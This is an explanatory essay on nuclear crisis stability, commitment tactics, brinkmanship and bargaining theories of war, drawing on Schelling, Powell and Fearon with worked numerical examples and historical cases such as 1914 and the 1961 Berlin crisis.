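Strategists use the term "crisis stability" to mean the absence of pressure on either side to attack first when war seems possible. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) defines it more narrowly, as neither side having, or thinking it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the harm from striking first with the harm from waiting and risking an enemy strike. Suppose, for illustration, that a country would suffer 100 units of harm if the enemy struck first and 80 if it struck first itself, because many enemy weapons would survive to retaliate. If waiting does no harm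 when no attack comes, the country should strike only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80 per cent. If it could destroy most of the enemy's weapons on the ground, and so suffer only 20 units of harm by striking first, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

Acton thinks such calculations cover only part of the problem. They leave out emotion, bad advice and poor communication. They also usually assume an all-out strike, although a frightened government seems more likely to use a few weapons to try to scare its opponent into backing down.

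Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, devoted a chapter to weapons and plans that reward haste, and Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints long extracts from it. A country can keep its ability to retaliate by launching its missiles and bombers before the enemy's weapons arrive. That may leave its leaders fifteen minutes to choose between risking a war over a false alarm and risking the loss of their forces to a real attack. The country can instead build a second-strike force that does not depend on warning, such as missiles in submarines or hardened silos. Its leaders then have time to check whether an alarm is real. Their rivals know this, so they have less reason to fear a panicked attack and can be calmer themselves. Schelling wrote that both sides can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if neither gains much by going first.

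Preparing for war can make it harder to wait. Bombers that take off on warning use fuel and tire their crews, so if they are recalled they are less ready and more vulnerable than before they left. Missiles with refrigerated fuel would have posed a similar problem, because crews could not keep them fuelled indefinitely. Israel could not keep its army of reservists mobilised for long either, because most of its able-bodied workers would be in uniform. Leaders who have ordered such preparations may soon have to choose between attacking and being weaker than if they had done nothing.

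No government has used nuclear weapons out of fear of an imminent nuclear attack, but Acton lists several that planned to or that put their forces on alert. Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Soviet planners were convinced that the Americans meant to pre-empt them. Early American plans also relied heavily on pre-emption. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear strike. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and in response the United States put five bomber bases on higher alert and dispersed planes from them.

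Declassified American documents cited by Acton indicate that the Soviet Union alerted its nuclear forces on 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling had believed that it avoided drastic alerts, perhaps in order not to make things worse. These cases are good evidence that fear of attack leads governments to prepare for war, but weaker evidence that it would lead them to start one, since none of the crises ended in a nuclear attack.

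### The dispute over 1914 and Pearl Harbor

Schelling's main historical example was the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914 the continental powers relied on railways to carry their reservists to the frontier within days, and each wanted its army there before the enemy's. Mobilisation was so complicated that it was hard to stop once it had begun, and stopping was dangerous because a half-mobilised army was exposed. A country took the same steps to defend itself as it would to attack, and its neighbours saw those steps as preparation for an attack.

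Full mobilisation would have been a sensible precaution for Russia against Germany, but it might have provoked the Germans to mobilise in return. Mobilising only against Austria would not have threatened Germany, but it would have left Russia exposed, because the army could not turn a partial mobilisation into a full one. Schelling thought that if a hundred miles of rough sea had separated each country from its most worrying enemy, the same technology would have given the advantage to the country being invaded.

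European leaders may have overestimated the advantage of attacking quickly. Van Evera (1984) described a "cult of the offensive" in Europe before the First World War, whose assumptions guided the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for rapid and decisive attacks on its neighbours. The fighting soon showed how hard it was to attack entrenched troops. If they did overestimate the advantage, perfectly rational leaders might have seen less need to hurry, and the danger was only partly due to the structure of the situation.

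A more basic objection is that haste did not cause the war. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's legacy, most historians now think the war resulted from a deliberate political process that neither mobilisation schedules nor military technology determined on their own. The essay quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argued that Schelling and other strategists had drawn the wrong lessons from 1914 about generals and events running out of control. He thought it more useful to ask "what should have been done politically" during the crisis and in the years before it.

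The essay similarly objects to using Pearl Harbor as the model of an attack out of the blue. Before the attack, the United States had demanded that Japan renounce its alliance with Germany and Italy, give up its gains in Southeast Asia and leave China. Both governments understood that these demands made war very likely. The attack on Hawaii surprised the Americans, who had thought an attack on the Philippines more likely, but the war itself did not. The essay finds little historical evidence that surprise attacks, accidents or unintended escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, have been the primary causes of modern wars.

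Acton replies that Schelling never claimed they were. On his reading, Schelling argued only that fear of being attacked first could push two sides into war if their relations were already badly strained, for whatever reason. That reading fits *The Strategy of Conflict*, which denies that weapons alone determine whether there is a conflict. But in *Strategy and Arms Control*, written around the same time, Schelling and Morton Halperin called military technology and military expectations "a main determinant" of the likelihood of war. The critics have a stronger case against that claim.

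Pearl Harbor does not support the idea that mutual fear of surprise can cause a war, because the two governments had conflicting aims that neither would give up. The evidence from 1914 is more mixed. If some leaders were willing to go to war, better railway plans might not have prevented it. But politics can explain the crisis without explaining why there was so little time to settle it. If Schelling described the Russian plans correctly, they took away an option the government might have used to gain time.

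### Why a first-strike advantage is not enough

A crisis can be stable even when each side would rather strike first than be struck. Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) found general conditions under which a game has a first-strike advantage and yet is completely stable. *Stability and the lack of control* (2009), the online edition of a chapter from Powell's 1990 book, adds that the probability of a general nuclear exchange in such games is zero. The proof assumes there are only two nuclear superpowers. With *M* superpowers, the crisis is still completely stable as long as each would strike first only if it thought the probability of war was above some threshold higher than (*M* − 1)/*M*.

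The reasoning seems to be roughly as follows. Suppose the powers move in turn, so that only one can strike first, and each would strike only if it thought the other more than 50 per cent likely to do so. They cannot both be right, because the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. At least one therefore has no reason to strike, and once the other sees this, it has nothing to fear. With three powers, the threshold must be above two thirds. In the earlier example, where striking first meant a loss of 80 and being struck a loss of 100, the threshold of 80 per cent is high enough to guarantee stability among four powers but not five.

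This reasoning covers only deliberate attacks, with one side moving at a time, whereas Schelling's game also allowed for mistaken attacks and simultaneous moves. Powell's result therefore doesn't refute Schelling's mechanism but adds a condition to it. A first-strike advantage is dangerous only if leaders also have some reason to think that war is likely, such as a faulty warning system or doubts about who controls the weapons. Powell concluded that the usual argument overemphasizes the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) likewise found that the solution to their models could change from restraint to pre-emption depending on the game's structure and the values they gave to the outcomes.

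*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) makes a similar distinction between a reason to use nuclear weapons first and a loss of control over escalation. It sorts crises into four types, with these examples and levels of risk:

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little reason to go first** | Border standoff between India and China at Doklam, 2017 (lowest risk) | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 (moderate risk, from uncontrolled escalation) |
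| **Strong reason to go first** | Kargil War between India and Pakistan, 1999 (moderate risk, from deliberate use) | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea (highest risk) |

On this view, the main danger in the Cuban crisis was that the leaders would lose control of events. Survivable weapons reduce that danger less than they reduce the temptation to strike first.

### Accidents that nobody chose

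In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or follow, and where each step leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices can make matters worse because they create new interactions. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory against the history of American nuclear forces and found more close calls than their good safety record had suggested.

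A false alarm in 1980 illustrates Perrow's point. Early on 3 June, screens at the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Bomber crews started their engines. But officers at NORAD, the air defence command that supplied the data, saw nothing on their own sensors, and the alert ended. The false alarm came from a routine safety check. NORAD tested its communication links by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty computer chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

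The structural danger in a false alarm comes from what leaders have reason to do once it sounds, not from the accident that sets it off, such as the failed chip or the householder's stumble on the stairs. In 1980 the United States had missile submarines at sea that would have survived an attack, so it risked little by spending a few minutes checking. A country whose whole force stood on a few airfields would have had a much stronger reason to launch.

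Perrow's argument also casts doubt on the assumption in Schelling's model that governments know how many false alarms they will get at each level of detection. If complex systems fail in ways that nobody foresees, governments will not know this, and the risk they accept may be higher than they think.

Schelling saw a serious conflict between reducing the number of weapons, which would leave fewer to have accidents with, and crisis stability. A country can doubt an alarm only if it has enough secure weapons, and a small or vulnerable force makes both its owner and its rival jumpy. He also thought some risk of accidental war might be useful, because governments have a reason not to start a small war if they fear it could get out of hand. He compared this to a canoe, in which people may be safer than in a rowboat because they behave more carefully.

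## Commitment and the deliberate use of shared risk

The danger that makes people careful in a canoe also lets each of them put pressure on the others. Schelling pointed out that the others won't believe a passenger who says he will drown everyone unless they row, but they may well row if he starts rocking the boat. Much of *The Strategy of Conflict* concerns such tactics, in which a rational party gains by giving up some control over what happens next. If both sides use these tactics, they can cause the disaster that each was only threatening.

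### Gaining by giving up options

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others expect a particular action. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy that hoped to frighten it away has to expect a fight.

Schelling's main example was the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer and that the seller would sell for as little as $16,000. Any price in between suits both better than no sale, so nothing in the situation determines the price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

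The seller's one way out is to offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and to threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the third person would get nothing. A commitment is therefore weak if it is easy to undo.

Negotiators often gain from a similar weakness. Union officials may stir up their members before wage talks until they could not accept a low offer and keep their jobs. A government can hold firm in tariff talks if its legislature has fixed the terms and will not meet again in time to change them. Schelling therefore doubted the common advice to give a good negotiator complete flexibility, since a negotiator who is free to concede will come under pressure to do so. (The reverse problem, a promise that one cannot bind oneself to keep, can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.)

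### When both sides commit

In Chicken, a driver who visibly locks his steering wheel leaves his opponent to choose between swerving and crashing. With the payoffs used earlier, the opponent scores −1 if he swerves, while the first driver scores 1, and both score −10 if they crash, so the opponent should swerve. The tactic depends on the driver committing first and on his opponent knowing that he has.

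Schelling showed how commitment goes wrong by imagining people who treat a certain oath as absolutely binding. If two of them bargain face to face, the first to swear to a price wins. If they bargain by post, each may sign an oath before the other's letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

Suppose the two drivers can lock their wheels only in private, before the race, and each discovers what the other has done once they are on the road. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver has locked his wheel. Locking is worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average, and leaving the wheel free is worth −*q* if two drivers who can both steer will both swerve. Locking is therefore better whenever *q* is below one in ten. Two drivers who each put the probability at one in twenty will both lock their wheels and crash, even if both estimated carefully. If they estimate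 correctly, each locks his wheel one time in ten and they crash once in a hundred races, the same rate as when they could not commit at all, because deciding whether to lock is the same game of Chicken played earlier.

A negotiator also has an advantage if he is known to be out of reach of messages, because his opponent cannot preempt his commitment by making one first. Schelling saw ways to reduce the danger. Negotiators who fear deadlock can agree to keep their talks secret, so that neither stakes a public reputation on an opening demand. They can also help each other back down, for instance by finding an interpretation of the other side's principle that allows a concession.

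In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo described an extreme version, which he called the commitment races problem, in a post about advanced AI systems. Suppose that two agents can predict each other well and can bind themselves to a policy. If one has already committed to never yielding and the other predicts this, the other's best response is to yield. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other, since further thought might reveal that the other has already committed and that it should now yield. Each tries to commit at an earlier stage of reasoning than the other, though not necessarily at an earlier time. Agents that hurry may commit to incompatible or foolish policies. The argument is about hypothetical agents, and it is weaker if they cannot prove their commitments to each other or can make commitments flexible enough to avoid a clash.

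### Intending what it would be irrational to do

Commitment is harder when it means threatening nuclear retaliation. According to Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, an influential group of strategists in the 1950s accepted that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal, and therefore irrational, but thought that a serious threat to start one in retaliation could still be rational. Philosophers have argued about whether both claims can be true. The difficulty comes from five premises that all look plausible:

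1. A rival will probably attack a country unless it expects the country to retaliate.
2. The rival would see through a bluff, so only a real intention to retaliate will deter it.
3. Forming that intention makes an attack so much less likely that it is the country's best choice.
4. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would save nobody and would invite further destruction, so it would be irrational.
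5. It is irrational to intend an act that one knows it would be irrational to perform.

The first three premises imply that the country should form the intention, and the last two imply that it should not.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) treated deterrent threats mainly as a moral problem, in which a nation may be right to intend to carry out a threat even though it has conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. We usually form an intention in order to perform the act, but a deterrent intention is useful because of its effect on the rival, whether or not the act would be a good one. Kavka thought a further difficulty remained, since people cannot form an intention just because having it would be useful.

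He illustrated the point in 1983 with a puzzle about a toxin. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin. But you know you will have no reason to drink it by the afternoon, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. A clear-headed leader who tries to intend a pointless retaliation is in the same position.

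David Gauthier rejected the fourth premise in a 1984 paper. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 30 per cent without a sincere threat to retaliate and 2 per cent with one. An attack does the country 10 units of harm, and retaliating adds another 10 by prolonging the war. The expected harm is 3 without the threat and 0.4 with it, even including the harm from retaliation, so the policy is clearly worth adopting. Once an attack has happened, though, by the usual theory of rational choice, retaliating is irrational because it raises the harm from 10 to 20. Gauthier held that if it was rational to adopt the policy as a whole, it is rational to carry it out. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) argued similarly that if a threat is morally legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate moral justification.

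The obvious reply is that the policy was valuable because it might prevent an attack, and by the time anyone has to retaliate, it has failed to. *On the Rationalist Solution*, which deals with the toxin puzzle, concludes that Gauthier has not ruled out "rational irrationality", in which it may be rational to form an intention but irrational to act on it. Gauthier revised parts of his 1984 position in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to MacIntosh, the later theory still defends keeping an assurance but no longer defends carrying out a threat. The difference seems to be that someone who keeps a bargain is still better off than if there had been no bargain, whereas a country that carries out a failed threat is worse off than if it had never made one. MacIntosh thinks an agent can solve this by first changing its aims so that it wants to carry out the threat.

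If Gauthier was right in 1984, flawless reasoners in a nuclear crisis could deter each other with sincere threats, and would destroy each other if deterrence failed. If Kavka was right, they might be unable to make such threats sincerely, and a rival who knew this would not fear them. Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, gave practical reasons to doubt the third premise: forming the intention might be too risky, might not work, or might damage relations with the rival. He also suggested there might be better ways to dissuade an attacker.

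### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's alternative is what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. A government that would never choose a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely, and refuse to stop until its rival gives way.

He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. A government switches on the box and shows its rival that nothing can stop the wheel until the rival complies. The rival may be quite sure that the government does not want war, but this is no comfort, because the government will not be deciding whether war starts.

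Real crises contain many sources of chance. Forces on alert may act on a false alarm, local commanders may exceed their orders, and a cabinet's decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. Schelling thought that limited wars worked partly by creating this kind of risk. Sending troops to resist a small invasion might frighten the invader even if the troops were sure to lose, because any fighting between great powers could grow into a war that neither could control. He described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper as one goes down, with the two adversaries roped together. Either may slip while trying not to, and will pull the other down too.

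The amount of risk that a rational state should accept is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 1 to a state, giving way is worth 0 and a nuclear disaster costs 20. If the state runs a risk *r* of disaster and is otherwise sure to win, it can expect

(1 − *r*) − 20*r*.

This is above zero as long as *r* is less than 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. A state that would never accept certain nuclear war to win a dispute should therefore accept a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war to win this one.

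A rival can use the same limit to decide how large a threat to make. Schelling found that if a state would gain 1 by defying a threat and lose *X* if the punishment followed, any chance of punishment above 1/(1 + *X*) is enough to deter it. For a disaster with a loss of 20, that threshold is again 1 in 21. A larger threat would gain nothing and could do harm, since the punishment may come before the other side has time to comply. If compliance only halves the chance of disaster, a threatener with the same stakes should not make a threat that carries a risk above 2 in 21.

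Forcing a rival to act is more dangerous than stopping it from acting. A government may be able to keep an enemy from advancing just by standing in the way and waiting, but to make the enemy withdraw, it has to start the danger and keep it going until the enemy moves.

### How much risk two rational states will run

These calculations allow only one side to hold out. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, modelled what happens when both sides do. In his model the risk of disaster grows for as long as a crisis lasts, and each state decides how high to let it go before giving way. He defined a state's resolve as the greatest risk it would run if that were sure to bring victory:

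*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*),

where *w* is the value of winning, *s* the cost of giving way and *d* the cost of disaster. With the values above, *R* is 1/21.

Powell compared the crisis to an unusual auction. The state willing to bid the higher risk wins the dispute, but both states have to run the lower risk, the level at which the loser gave up. If both states know which of them is more resolute, the weaker one knows it will be outbid, so it gives way at once and there is no crisis. This holds even if neither knows exactly how resolute the other is. Brinkmanship needs doubt about who would hold out longer, so that each state may think it will probably win. In Powell's examples, as a state comes to look tougher to its rival, the danger first rises and then falls, because at both extremes it is fairly clear who would win.

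For a simple illustration, suppose that each state's resolve is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, that each knows only its own, and that giving way costs nothing. In the equilibrium where both states follow the same rule, Powell's payoffs imply the following:

| Resolve | Risk at which the state gives way |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4.1% |
| 15% | 13.4% |
| 18% | 27.9% |

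Most states stop well short of their resolve, because holding on does not guarantee victory. The most determined states go beyond it. A state with a resolve of 18 per cent can end up running a total risk of 28 per cent, which it would have refused at the outset even for certain victory. It continues because the danger it has already survived no longer counts, and at each moment it only has to decide whether the chance that its rival is about to give way justifies a little more risk.

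Averaged over all pairs of states, the chance of disaster in this example is about 3.4 per cent. In every one of these crises, both sides would have been better off if the eventual loser had given way immediately. Neither could know which of them that would be. (With the different beliefs Powell assumed in his main example, the danger is lower, and a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.)

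In this model, safety measures can fail to reduce the danger or even increase it. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous makes no difference, because states hold on for longer if the risk grows more slowly. A missile defence makes a state bolder by reducing the harm it expects. If a defence cut the harm from a disaster from 20 to 9, the state's resolve would rise from 1 in 21 to 1 in 10. Powell concluded that unless an American missile defence was extremely effective, it would probably increase the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States. This would happen even if American leaders knew exactly how well the defence worked, because they would rationally press harder in a crisis.

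Some critics took brinkmanship theory to mean that leaders are eager to run risks, and objected that real leaders are not. Powell replied that the states in the model hate the risk but sometimes hate backing down even more. He thought this fitted Marc Trachtenberg's findings about American officials in the Cuban missile crisis. The officials believed that war could come without anyone coldly deciding to start it, accepted some risk of that, and deliberately used the risk to influence the Soviet Union. These findings are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they do not test the model's predictions about how far states will go.

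Risks that are each worth taking can add up to a total risk nobody would accept. If each crisis carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 20 of them is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54 per cent, which leaves a 46 per cent chance of disaster. Even at 1 per cent per crisis, the chance of disaster would be 18 per cent.

This assumes that the crises are independent and equally dangerous, which real ones probably are not. Richard Betts, whom Powell quotes, thought the early confrontations over Berlin and Cuba had taught the superpowers how far they could push each other, which would help explain why the later Cold War was calmer. But a government should be cautious about taking reassurance from having survived a crisis. As Schelling wrote, someone who has lived through one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the next will be safer.

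### The Berlin memo

In 1961 Schelling had a chance to recommend these ideas to a president. The Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany that Western troops could not have held in a conventional war. In his report to the American government, Acheson treated the crisis as a "test of will" that the United States had to win before it could negotiate.

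On 5 July Schelling wrote a paper on how to use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he thought an early threat of all-out war would not be credible and that using nuclear weapons to win a local battle would serve little purpose. He recommended planning instead for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The first few weapons should show Soviet leaders that the risk of general war had risen, and the targets they destroyed would be incidental.

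Kennedy's staff sent him the paper on 21 July. The covering note, *Memorandum for the President* (1961), called the paper "very intelligent" and criticized the Defense Department's plans for still containing a "hideous jump" from conventional fighting to a single all-out attack. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy recorded that the paper made a deep impression on the president.

Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, thought this kind of plan would fail. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, describes a White House meeting on 10 October at which Kennedy asked whether the country could use nuclear weapons selectively without ending up in a general nuclear war. Nitze answered that limited use would greatly increase the Soviet temptation to launch a full strategic attack. He said that if the United States was going to use nuclear weapons at all, it should seriously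 consider launching such an attack first. In a 1983 interview he called Schelling's approach "a mug's game". If one side used three weapons, he said, the other might use six, and the first would reply with twelve, until one of them decided to gain the advantage of striking first.

Nitze identified a serious gap in the theory. In Powell's model, disaster comes from events that neither side controls, and each side can stop the crisis by giving way. But a demonstration strike also gives the enemy strong evidence that a larger attack is coming. A leader who would strike first only if he thought the chance of being attacked was above 80 per cent might well think it was that high after a nuclear weapon exploded on his territory. He could then start the war deliberately, and the side that fired the demonstration shot would have reason to expect this and attack first. Nitze's alternative was no safer,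 since it meant beginning with the war that Schelling was trying to avoid.

The memo is also in tension with *Strategy and Arms Control*, in which Schelling and Halperin proposed ways to make an unwanted war less likely. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* treats the two projects as opposed, because one tries to remove the risk of unintended war and the other uses it to apply pressure. They are partly compatible. Secure forces and reliable warning systems make war less likely on an ordinary day, when nobody gains from the risk, and still leave some danger for governments to exploit in a crisis. But a government that relies on that danger has a reason not to remove all of it, and Nalebuff's result suggests that its leaders might respond to safer crises by staying in them longer.

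Kennedy never had to try the plan. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which would have ended Western rights in Berlin. Nitze credited American nuclear superiority, although the United States had been just as superior when the crisis began in 1958. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* attributes the eventual settlement to a political bargain in which the United States agreed to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

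## Why bargaining can fail when a deal would benefit both sides

The settlement over Berlin left both sides better off than a war would have, and in principle almost any dispute between states could end that way. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why some do not. War kills people and destroys property, so the two sides have less to divide afterwards. Even a winner that gains more than it spends would have done better to get the same result without fighting. To explain a war between rational states, we therefore need to know what stopped them from reaching a deal that both would have preferred, as well as what each had to gain from fighting.

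*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) reports that widely used textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining. The older view was that states fight because victory is worth the losses.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A will win all of it with probability 0.6, and each side will suffer losses worth 0.1 whoever wins. A can then expect 0.5 from war (0.6 minus 0.1) and B can expect 0.3 (0.4 minus 0.1). A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both sides.

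If *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs are *a* and *b*, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, so its width is the sum of the two costs. A change in military strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, for example, the range would run from 0.8 to 1. A grievance is not enough to cause a war either. If A holds only 0.4 of the territory and threatens to fight for more, B is better off handing over another 0.1 and keeping 0.5 than fighting for an expected 0.3.

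Fearon used this result against several familiar explanations of war. Waltz had written that wars occur because nothing prevents them, since no world government can punish the states that start them. Fearon agreed that this matters but argued that it does not explain why states would choose such an expensive way to settle a dispute.

The result rests on three assumptions. The states must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they must be able to divide the prize, or compensate each other for it.

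### Information that neither side can safely share

Two states may fail to find the range because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A will hold out for at least 0.7 and B for at least 0.5, and no division satisfies both. But rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each state must know something the other does not, such as the quality of its troops or the intentions of an ally. Each should also realise that the other may have good reason to be confident. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could find a deal.

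States can also misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must either accept or resist by going to war. Both know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1 of the prize, but only B knows its own cost. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.1. If A demands 0.7 of the prize, B will accept in either case (assuming it accepts when indifferent). If A demands 0.9, B will accept if its cost is 0.3 but fight if it is 0.1. The larger demand is worth 0.74 to A on average, more than the 0.7 it could get without risking war, so A makes it and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war.

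A would learn nothing by asking B what war would cost it, because B would say 0.1 whether its cost was 0.1 or 0.3. If A believed that answer, it would demand less, and a B whose cost was really 0.3 would keep 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1. Fearon proved that in this kind of game, as long as A doesn't choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and talk doesn't change the risk of war. Talk could help in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race because some governments mainly wanted to match their rival, whereas B always wants A to demand less.

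To be believed, B has to take a step whose consequences a state less willing to fight would not accept. It might mobilise troops, or make a public promise that its leaders would lose political support for breaking. The most convincing steps often create a real risk of war, since a state that is ready to fight has less to fear from them. A rational state may therefore run such a risk just to show that it is serious.

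Fearon found examples in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

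Sometimes a state wants its rival to know how strong it is but cannot prove it without giving up a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

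### Deals that one side would break

In the second kind of failure, both sides know the odds and the costs and can see a deal that would benefit them, but at least one would later have reason to break it. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Both sides lose because at least one cannot bind itself to keep the deal, whereas the buyer in Schelling's house sale gained by binding himself.

A large first-strike advantage can leave no deal that both sides would keep. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if B did, and that each side would lose 0.1 from fighting. A can expect 0.6 from attacking, so it will keep to a deal only if its share is at least 0.6. B would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first, so it can expect 0.5 from attacking and will keep to a deal only if A's share is at most 0.5, which means that no share is acceptable to both.

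More generally, write *f* for A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* for its chance if B does. A will keep to a share *x* only if *x* is at least *f* − *a*, and B will do so only if *x* is at most *s* + *b*. Both can hold only if

*f* − *s* ≤ *a* + *b*.

In the example, striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.3, which is more than the combined costs of war (0.2), so no deal can last. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war. If A attacked first, it could expect 0.6 and B 0.2, so both would do better with a deal that gave A 0.7 and B 0.3. But B could expect 0.5 from attacking first, so it would have reason to break that deal. If A got 0.55 and B 0.45, each side could still gain 0.05 by attacking while the other held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the case of Schelling's householder and burglar, who both liked peace best. Repeating the game may not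 help, because the victim of a successful attack may not survive to retaliate.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused many wars. Even in 1914, European leaders had lived in peace for years with the same weapons and railways. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages make other problems worse by narrowing the range. If the gap in the example were 0.15, the range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05, leaving much less room for error about what the other side would accept.

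Fearon thought preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival because the rival is growing stronger, was more common. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a gain next period at 0.9 of the same gain now. The whole stream of prizes is then worth 10. The winner of a war takes the whole stream, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. A would probably win today, but B is about to become much stronger.

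| | A's chance of winning | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| From the next period on | 30% | 2 | 6 |

If A waits, B can give it at most this period's entire prize now, worth 1. After that, B only has to match the 2 that A could get by fighting then, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting therefore brings A at most 2.8, while fighting now brings it 5, so A attacks.

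The war leaves A and B with 8 between them instead of 10. If they agreed that A would get 60 per cent of the prize in every period, A would have 6 and B 4, and both would be better off than if they fought now. B would gladly promise this, but in the next period it could get 6 by fighting and only 4 by keeping its promise, and A can foresee this.

The problem would remain even if B were more generous. Because B can always get 6 by fighting in the next period, A cannot believe any promise that leaves it more than the other 4, which is worth 3.6 today. Even if A also received this period's whole prize, it would have 4.6, which is still less than 5.

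A slower change would be less dangerous. If A's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a period for six periods, B could avoid war by giving A 0.95 of the first period's prize. A could accept because it could still fight for nearly as much in the next period, so B would have to make another good offer then.

Neither side in this example is mistaken about anything, including the other's motives. Fearon stressed that A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B was stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. The same reasoning could apply to any sudden source of strength, including a rival's coming advantage in AI. A rising state may be able to prevent the war by giving up some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

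### Sudden shifts in power

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these cases have the same cause. If one side is about to become stronger, its rival will fight whenever what the rising side could get by force later, discounted to the present, exceeds what it could get by force now by more than peace would save. In the last example, fighting is worth 3 to B now and will be worth 6 in the next period, or 5.4 in today's terms. This rise of 2.4 is greater than the 2 that peace would save, so B's rival will fight.

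First-strike advantages work in the same way because negotiating itself shifts power. If A talks instead of attacking, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A concession can also shift power if what is conceded is useful in war. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use the advantage to demand more. Fearon later showed that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the odds only slightly. The danger arises when a small transfer of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a lot.

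Powell treated indivisible stakes as a commitment problem too. Fearon had accepted that states might fight over something they could not share, such as the Spanish throne, although he thought they could usually find some form of compensation. Powell pointed out that they could always hold a lottery. If A had a 0.6 chance of winning, the lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war would be worth only 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. But the loser would have nothing and could still expect something from fighting, so it might not accept the result.

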